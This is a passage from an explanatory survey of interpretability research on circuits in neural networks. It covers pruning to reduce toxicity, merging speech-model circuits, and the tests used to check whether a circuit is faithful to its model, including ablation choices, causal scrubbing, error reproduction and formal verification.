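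**Unwanted behaviour.** Here each part's score is its relevance on ordinary text minus its relevance on examples of the unwanted behaviour, and the parts with the lowest scores are deleted first. A neuron with a relevance of 0.1 on ordinary text and 0.9 on toxic text scores −0.8, so it is deleted before a neuron with a relevance of 0.9 on both, which scores 0 and is safer to keep. Deleting 100 neurons, about 0.3 percent of those in the chosen layers, made OPT's responses less toxic on average without raising its perplexity on ordinary text. Deleting about 7,000 individual weights made its text less repetitive.

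Hatefi and colleagues measured both improvements on the same prompts they used to compute the scores. They chose the 93 toxic prompts because the original responses were extremely toxic, so almost any change to the model might produce milder ones. But LRP reduced toxicity more than Wanda or plain gradients, which suggests that the choice of neurons matters. Another problem is that the repetition test includes prompts such as "Stop, stop, stop" and "Repeat this forever:", for which a repetitive continuation is reasonable.

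### Combining circuits

Another approach is to try to assemble a new system from several circuits, rather than cut one task out of a model. *CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) starts with 39 DiscoGP circuits from the speech model HuBERT, each of which detects one English vowel or consonant. Merging two circuits by keeping every weight that belongs to either worked badly. Some circuits keep 2 to 3 percent of their weights and others 15 to 20 percent, so the denser one dominates. A weight that helps one circuit can also harm the other.

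Wei and colleagues balance two circuits by scaling each circuit's weights according to its density. If one keeps 2 percent of a matrix and the other keeps 18 percent, the geometric mean is 6 percent, so they multiply the first circuit's mask by 3 and the second's by one-third. They then go through the model one matrix at a time and share a matrix only if each detector's F1 score, which combines missed sounds and false alarms, stays within 0.02 of its original value.

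To combine many circuits, the method merges pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. With 16 circuits, this takes 64 checks per matrix, compared with 135 when adding one circuit at a time. If a larger group can't share a matrix, the smaller groups that already share it continue to do so. On 15 vowels, the merged circuits were 81.8 percent accurate, compared with 82.3 percent for separate circuits and 86.4 percent for the full HuBERT model with a classifier.

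To transcribe a syllable, the system uses another circuit to determine whether the vowel or the consonant comes first, then uses the merged detectors to identify the two sounds. It was right 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.0 percent when separate circuits replaced the merged detectors.

None of the 39 circuits can transcribe a syllable alone. In combination, their ability to do so comes largely from the step that puts two recognised sounds in order. At least some of the sounds share 99.5 percent of the matrices, but all of them share only 30.3 percent. The remaining 69.7 percent need more than one version, and Wei and colleagues report no gain in speed.

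### Longer answers and unfamiliar inputs

An IOI circuit has to get only one token right, but a written answer requires many suitable tokens in a row. If a circuit chose a suitable token 99 percent of the time and any mistake ruined the answer, only 37 percent of 100-token answers would be free of mistakes.

Experiments on step-by-step reasoning suggest that models can lose far fewer parts when they write long answers. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) removed attention heads from four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and tested them on school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by half after only 12 to 15 percent of the heads were removed, whereas García-Carrasco and colleagues had deleted almost 99 percent of GPT-2 small's heads on the acronym task. The gap is partly due to method, because Mishra scored the heads by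 mean ablation but removed them by setting them to zero, and did not recompute the scores as heads were removed.

The choice of tokens used to score heads can also affect the pruned model's accuracy. By the time a model gives its final answer, it has usually written that answer in its reasoning and only needs to copy it. When heads were scored on the final answer, a single head received at least 96 percent of the total importance in two of the models, which left the ranking of the others almost arbitrary. Scoring heads by their effect on the reasoning text instead gave 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points higher accuracy in the two smaller models, with the same number of heads removed. Results for the larger models varied too much to show which scoring method was better.

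Single MLP neurons were even harder to score because their effects were too small to measure reliably. Rankings became reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons. In 90 percent of these groups, removing all the neurons together had the opposite effect to the sum of the effects of removing them separately. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) instead measures the importance of whole heads on reasoning problems and uses those scores to choose individual weights to remove.

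Parts deleted from a model, unlike ablated parts, can't be switched back on for unfamiliar inputs. The smaller model's biases are averages over the extraction prompts and may be wrong for other inputs. Researchers have barely tested how much this matters. Shijo and colleagues used new images, but from the same benchmarks and in the same question format. García-Carrasco and colleagues used one template per task. Michaud and colleagues hope that narrow models will be safer because they lack dangerous skills, but they tested their pruned Llama models only on Python, so it is unknown which other skills those models lost.

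## How can one tell whether a circuit shows what the full model does?

A circuit that can do a task on its own may still do it differently from the full model. A mask search can find a circuit that recognises vowels even in a network with random weights. Researchers therefore use several tests, and a circuit can pass some and fail others.

### One model, three circuits

Suppose part d outputs 1, and parts a and b each copy it. The model outputs min(1, a + b), so either copy is enough to give the right answer, 1. Ablated parts output 0.

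| Circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output of the model without it | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0 | 0 | no | yes | no | – |
| d, a | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| d, a, b | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Suppose a model can do a task by two routes, one using components d and a, the other using d and b. The circuit with d and a is faithful, because its output matches the full model's. It is also sufficient, and it is necessary in that the model fails without it, but only because both routes need d. The circuit still leaves out b, which does the same job as a.

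Wang and colleagues' completeness test for IOI circuits would detect the missing part. It removes the same set of parts K from the circuit C and the full model M, then compares their performance F:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If K contains only a, the circuit outputs 0 and the model outputs 1. The difference should be small for every K, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Yu and colleagues instead checked how well the model does the task once the circuit is removed. The circuit with d and a would pass this simpler check.

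Adding b makes the circuit complete, but then removing either copy alone would not change the output. When a model has redundant routes, a circuit cannot be both complete and as small as possible.

Finding a small circuit is difficult if parts cancel each other. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and six parts. It outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1. One part copies x2, two copy x1, two output 1 if x1 and x2 differ, and one always outputs 0. The two pairs cancel, so the network's output is always x2, and the first part alone would be enough. But a search that removes one part at a time, as ACDC does, would drop only the part that outputs 0. Removing one member of a pair would leave the other uncancelled and change the output, so the search would stop at five parts.

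Hadad and colleagues prove that a one-at-a-time search avoids this problem if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Transformers can violate that condition, because some heads lower the score of the right answer.

### When the model repairs itself

Redundancy is harder to detect when ablating one component changes how others behave. The backup heads in GPT-2 small, for example, do little until the main name-copying heads are ablated. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues used the term "hydra effect" for a similar response, in which another component takes over after an important head or layer is ablated.

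Suppose a main head adds 4 to the right answer's score and a backup head adds nothing. When researchers ablate the main head, the backup receives the changed residual stream and adds 3, so the score falls by only 1. If they instead cut only the edge from the main head to the output, the backup still receives the main head's normal output and adds nothing, so the score falls by 4. Cutting the edge therefore measures what the head normally contributes, while ablating the head measures how much the model depends on it.

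In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues found a case where ablating edges one at a time hides their effect. Removing any one of the three edges in their smallest IOI circuit from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Ordinary redundancy does not easily explain this result. The three edges form a single chain, so cutting one should already stop the signal along it, and it is unclear why a second cut does so much more damage.

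### Zeros or substitutes?

All these tests depend on what replaces the ablated parts. Yu and colleagues argue that averages and altered prompts leave too much information in the model. As evidence, they compared the vectors that edges carry on original IOI prompts with the replacement vectors. The cosine similarity was 0.943 for averages and 0.996 for altered prompts, but only 0.597 for an unrelated sentence.

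With everything else in the model set to zero, ACDC's circuits scored 51.6 percent on IOI, close to guessing, and 0.1 percent on factual questions, but 85.2 percent on grammatical agreement. DiscoGP's edge circuits kept a similar share of the edges and scored 100 percent on IOI and 95.5 percent on agreement.

The similarity figures are weak evidence that the replacements reveal the answer. Suppose a vector is (10, 1) when the first name is right and (10, −1) when the second is. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though the coordinate that encodes the answer has the opposite sign. They may share only general information, such as that the next word should be a name.

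The accuracy figures show that ACDC's circuits for IOI and factual questions cannot work alone. But ACDC normally searches by replacing activations with those from altered prompts, so it can drop parts whose contribution the replacements supply. Chen and colleagues ran it on IOI with both kinds of ablation. Its circuits averaged 353 edges and 90.8 percent accuracy with altered prompts, compared with 2,195 edges and 87.5 percent accuracy with zeros. ACDC can therefore find circuits that work with zeros, but they are about six times as large.

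*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues against testing whether a part of a model matters by setting its output to zero. When researchers say that a part doesn't matter, they usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model would work equally well if that output were zero. Zeros can also put the model in a state it never normally enters. Redwood Research has the same objection to averages. It prefers to use the part's output on another randomly chosen input, which keeps the usual range of values but breaks their connection with the current input.

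Gao and colleagues defend using averages, which they calculate over all the training text. They accept that an average may be an unnatural value, but they expect unnatural values to harm a circuit much more often than they help it, which would make a good score unlikely to be an accident.

They object more strongly to swapping values between paired prompts. In one version of their set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, though the name varies from pair to pair. The part of the model that copies the name gives the same output on both prompts, so swapping its output changes nothing. A circuit could leave this part out and still get a perfect score, although the model needs it. In early experiments, paired prompts made good scores much easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying.

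The kinds of ablation differ in what the removed parts still supply:

| Replacement | What the circuit gets for free |
|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing |
| Average over general text | Whatever is constant across all text |
| Average over task-like prompts | Whatever those prompts have in common |
| Value from a paired prompt | Everything the two prompts share |

### How much the score can move

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares the methods of seven earlier studies and finds that no two are the same. Besides the replacement value, researchers have to choose how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, and which token positions to include. They can also start from an altered prompt and restore the original values, and can intervene on either the circuit or everything outside it.

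Miller and colleagues retested the hand-found IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported recovered 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues had ablated heads at particular token positions, replacing their outputs with averages. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, still at particular positions, the median score rose well above 100 percent. This version best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores, and some versions scored below zero, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

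The percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives 100 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. Some single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100 percent can therefore hide large errors in both directions.

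The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct, as it does in one of the compiled transformers that Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC. In this model, an edge from the input to an attention head carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every text. The edge seems unnecessary if its value is replaced with one from another text, because the positions are preserved, but it seems essential if its value is set to zero, because the positions are lost.

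Conmy and colleagues counted that edge as part of the correct circuit when they tested search methods that use altered inputs, which is why ACDC appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit according to the kind of ablation used, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

The dispute over zeros is thus partly about what the task includes. A circuit tested with zeros has to determine both that the next word should be a name and which name it should be, whereas a circuit tested with averages over similar prompts only has to determine which name. Scores from the two tests are therefore not comparable, though neither test is wrong.

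### Causal scrubbing

The tests described so far check which parts a circuit needs. Causal scrubbing also checks an explanation of what each part computes. The researcher states what information each part is supposed to carry, and the method replaces every activation the explanation allows it to.

Redwood Research gives the example of a model that receives three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D reports whether at least one check succeeded. A further part, C, is supposedly irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), a test could go as follows:

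1. Choose another input on which D should give the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. Replace A's output with its output on an input whose first number is also above 3, such as (4, 9, 1).
3. Replace B's output with its output on an input whose second number is also 3 or less, such as (1, 2, 8).
4. Replace C's output with its output on any random input.
5. Run D on these replacements and continue to the model's output.

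If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well after the replacements as it did before. In larger models, the method repeats these steps backward through every part. Because the method makes all the replacements together, small mistakes in an explanation can add up.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. They scored each explanation on a scale where 100 percent is the model's normal performance and 0 percent is its performance with shuffled labels. An explanation of how two of the important heads work recovered 88 percent. An explanation of how a third head works recovered 84 percent, and the two explanations combined recovered 72 percent.

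The researchers also tested an explanation of induction, a language model's ability to continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. The simple explanation recovered only 35 percent of performance, but it recovered 86 percent after they added more routes between the heads.

Gao and colleagues' sparse circuits do not fully pass this test. Only some of them allow swaps between values that supposedly mean the same thing. The test would also allow the output of a part outside the circuit to be replaced with any value from the training text. In early experiments, this requirement was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

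The number of discarded parts may help explain the difference. Suppose 100 of them each add a value to a logit, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Mean ablation adds exactly 0, but independent random values typically add up to an error of about 1, which is enough to change a close decision even if no single part matters much.

A wrong explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, the method can't show which one a part of the model detects. An explanation can also look better than it is if it leaves out a part that normally suppresses a useful shortcut. Finally, the method can't swap values that are only approximately equal in meaning, which testing a continuous feature might require.

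Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, later wrote that the poor results helped persuade the team to stop interpretability research. Shlegeris doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy examples, and suggests judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Another contributor replied that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the test.

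### Many circuits for one task

A circuit can also pass the usual tests without being the only one that does. Chen and colleagues showed this for IOI by penalising a second search for reusing the first circuit's edges, and they did the same for other tasks:

penalty = (1/|E|) × Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e of the first circuit

Here |E| is the number of possible edges, and σ(l_e) indicates how strongly the search favours keeping edge e. The table gives the accuracy of each pair of circuits and the share of their combined edges that both contain, all in percent.

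| Task | First circuit | Second circuit | Shared edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100 | 100 | 4.1 |
| Pronoun gender | 96.0 | 95.3 | 6.2 |
| Pronoun number | 98.0 | 91.3 | 5.3 |
| Noun number | 100 | 96.2 | 5.8 |
| Docstring | 98.9 | 100 | 11.0 |

In 20 searches for IOI circuits with this penalty, the circuits averaged 99.6 percent accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Other methods also gave varying results. ACDC found different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it tested heads within a layer. EAP's circuits changed when the prompts used different names, although the names are irrelevant to the task.

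Chen and colleagues attribute this to the huge number of possible edge combinations. Many combinations can add up to nearly the same result, and small differences don't matter if the right answer has a clear lead. Suppose six edges each add 1 to the right answer's lead, and a lead of 3 is enough. Any three edges then make a sufficient circuit, which gives 20 three-edge circuits, including ten pairs of circuits that share no edges.

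But in this example the full model uses all six edges, and the 20 circuits are parts of that one larger computation. Finding many sufficient circuits therefore does not prove that a model has many separate mechanisms, though it does undermine the claim that a search has found the only mechanism. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the circuits are meaningful and causally relevant, but that each is only one of many possible ways to do the task.

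They also say that the alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally. Their main experiments don't establish this, because they run each circuit with everything else set to zero. A search under those conditions may combine parts in a way the full model doesn't. Stricter requirements reduce the variation. Edge Pruning's circuits overlap more when they must match all the model's probabilities. ACDC's circuits shared 29 percent of their combined edges when activations outside the circuit were replaced with those from altered prompts, compared with 4 percent when they were replaced with zeros.

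Another reply is that some edges might still be essential. When Chen and colleagues removed the three edges of their smallest circuit from the IOI circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3 percent. When they searched again without those edges, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80 percent. They then separated the prompts by the order of the names, found accurate circuits for each group without those edges, and concluded that the edges are not indispensable. However, the correct name is always in the same place within each group, so the new circuits could be using its position, which would make the task much easier than ordinary IOI.

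### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

If a circuit shows how the model works, it should also reproduce the model's errors. When errors are rare, failing to reproduce them barely affects average scores. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that was always right would agree with the model 99.1 percent of the time without reproducing any of its errors.

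Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. These are the results with mean ablation:

| IOI circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-found, 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
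| Edge Pruning, 256–268 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The hand-found circuit has nearly the same average logit difference as the model but fails to reproduce about 85 percent of the model's errors. The three automatic methods searched for circuits that match the model's probabilities, so a search bias toward right answers cannot explain their results.

Errors may be harder for a circuit to reproduce because they are often close decisions. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with equally close right answers. On one set of science questions, a circuit with 2 percent of Llama-3.1 8B's edges reproduced 80.0 percent of all right answers, 54.9 percent of errors, and 46.7 percent of the close right answers. Close decisions therefore account for the gap between errors and right answers on that set. On IOI, a gap remained between errors and equally close right answers for all the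 circuits in the table.

Giving the full model's errors half the total weight in ACDC's search raised the circuit's agreement with the model on those errors from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7 to 91.0 percent. Adding missing parts to the hand-found circuit worked better. Zhang and colleagues searched for useful additions and chose 63 pairs of an attention head and a token position. On 26,000 new prompts, these additions raised agreement on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 percent and lowered agreement on right answers by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3 percent of the errors.

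The additions also helped explain the mistakes. In sentences with phrases such as "gave a bone to", the researchers replaced the information from the object with that from the word "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 errors that the additions had recovered. The object being given affects how the model suppresses the repeated name, even though it should be irrelevant to IOI. The original circuit explained reasonably well how GPT-2 usually succeeds, but it left out influences that make it fail.

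An EAP-IG circuit for the docstring task reproduced 69.4 percent of the full model's errors and 65.6 percent of its right answers, so circuits do not always reproduce errors poorly. Zhang and colleagues consider error reproduction necessary, but not sufficient, to show that a circuit uses the model's mechanism.

### New kinds of input

A simplified model can match the original on familiar inputs and differ from it on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model had to find the most recent one still open.

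They then simplified the second attention layer by keeping only the main directions of its queries and keys, calculated from training sequences. With just four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect but the simplified model often gave different answers, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

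Another simplification made each token attend only to its highest-scoring token. The simplified model matched the original except on sequences with deeper nesting than in training, where the original was about 75 percent accurate and the simplified model did slightly better. Friedman and colleagues also trained larger transformers on Java code and tested them on other programming languages. The simplified models were less faithful on these new inputs too.

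Pruned circuits differ from these simplifications, but the search for them also depends on a sample of inputs. A circuit should therefore predict what the full model does on inputs unlike those in the search. For example, Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit correctly predicted that the full model would fail on long nested lists.

### Statistical tests and guarantees

More formal tests can show how far a result extends beyond the sample. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit and whether the circuit is minimal, and applies them to six published circuits. The docstring circuit passed the minimality test, but two circuits could lose 20 percent of their edges with little effect.

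Hadad and colleagues go further and prove that a circuit stays close to its model over a whole range of inputs. For every input z within a small distance of the chosen examples, they require

‖circuit(z) − model(z)‖ ≤ δ

where δ is the largest difference they allow. They join the circuit and the model into one network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that proves facts about neural networks, then checks whether any input in the range breaks the limit. The search removes a part only if the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit still meets the requirement.

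They compared this with the same search using only sample inputs. All the certified circuits met the requirement over the whole range, and the second column of the table gives the share of ordinary circuits that did.

| Images | Ordinary circuits that met it | Parts, ordinary | Parts, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
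| Digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits are only slightly larger than those from the ordinary search, but they take longer to find, since the ordinary search takes less than a second. Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit tolerates a whole range of replacement values, which addresses part of the dispute over ablation. Of the circuits found by replacing values with zeros or averages, between 33 and 63 percent passed this test, depending on the images and the method.

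Hadad and colleagues have so far used the method only on small image networks, because verifiers cannot yet handle the largest models. The proof also covers only inputs close to the chosen examples, so it would not rule out the failures that Friedman and colleagues found on new bracket patterns.
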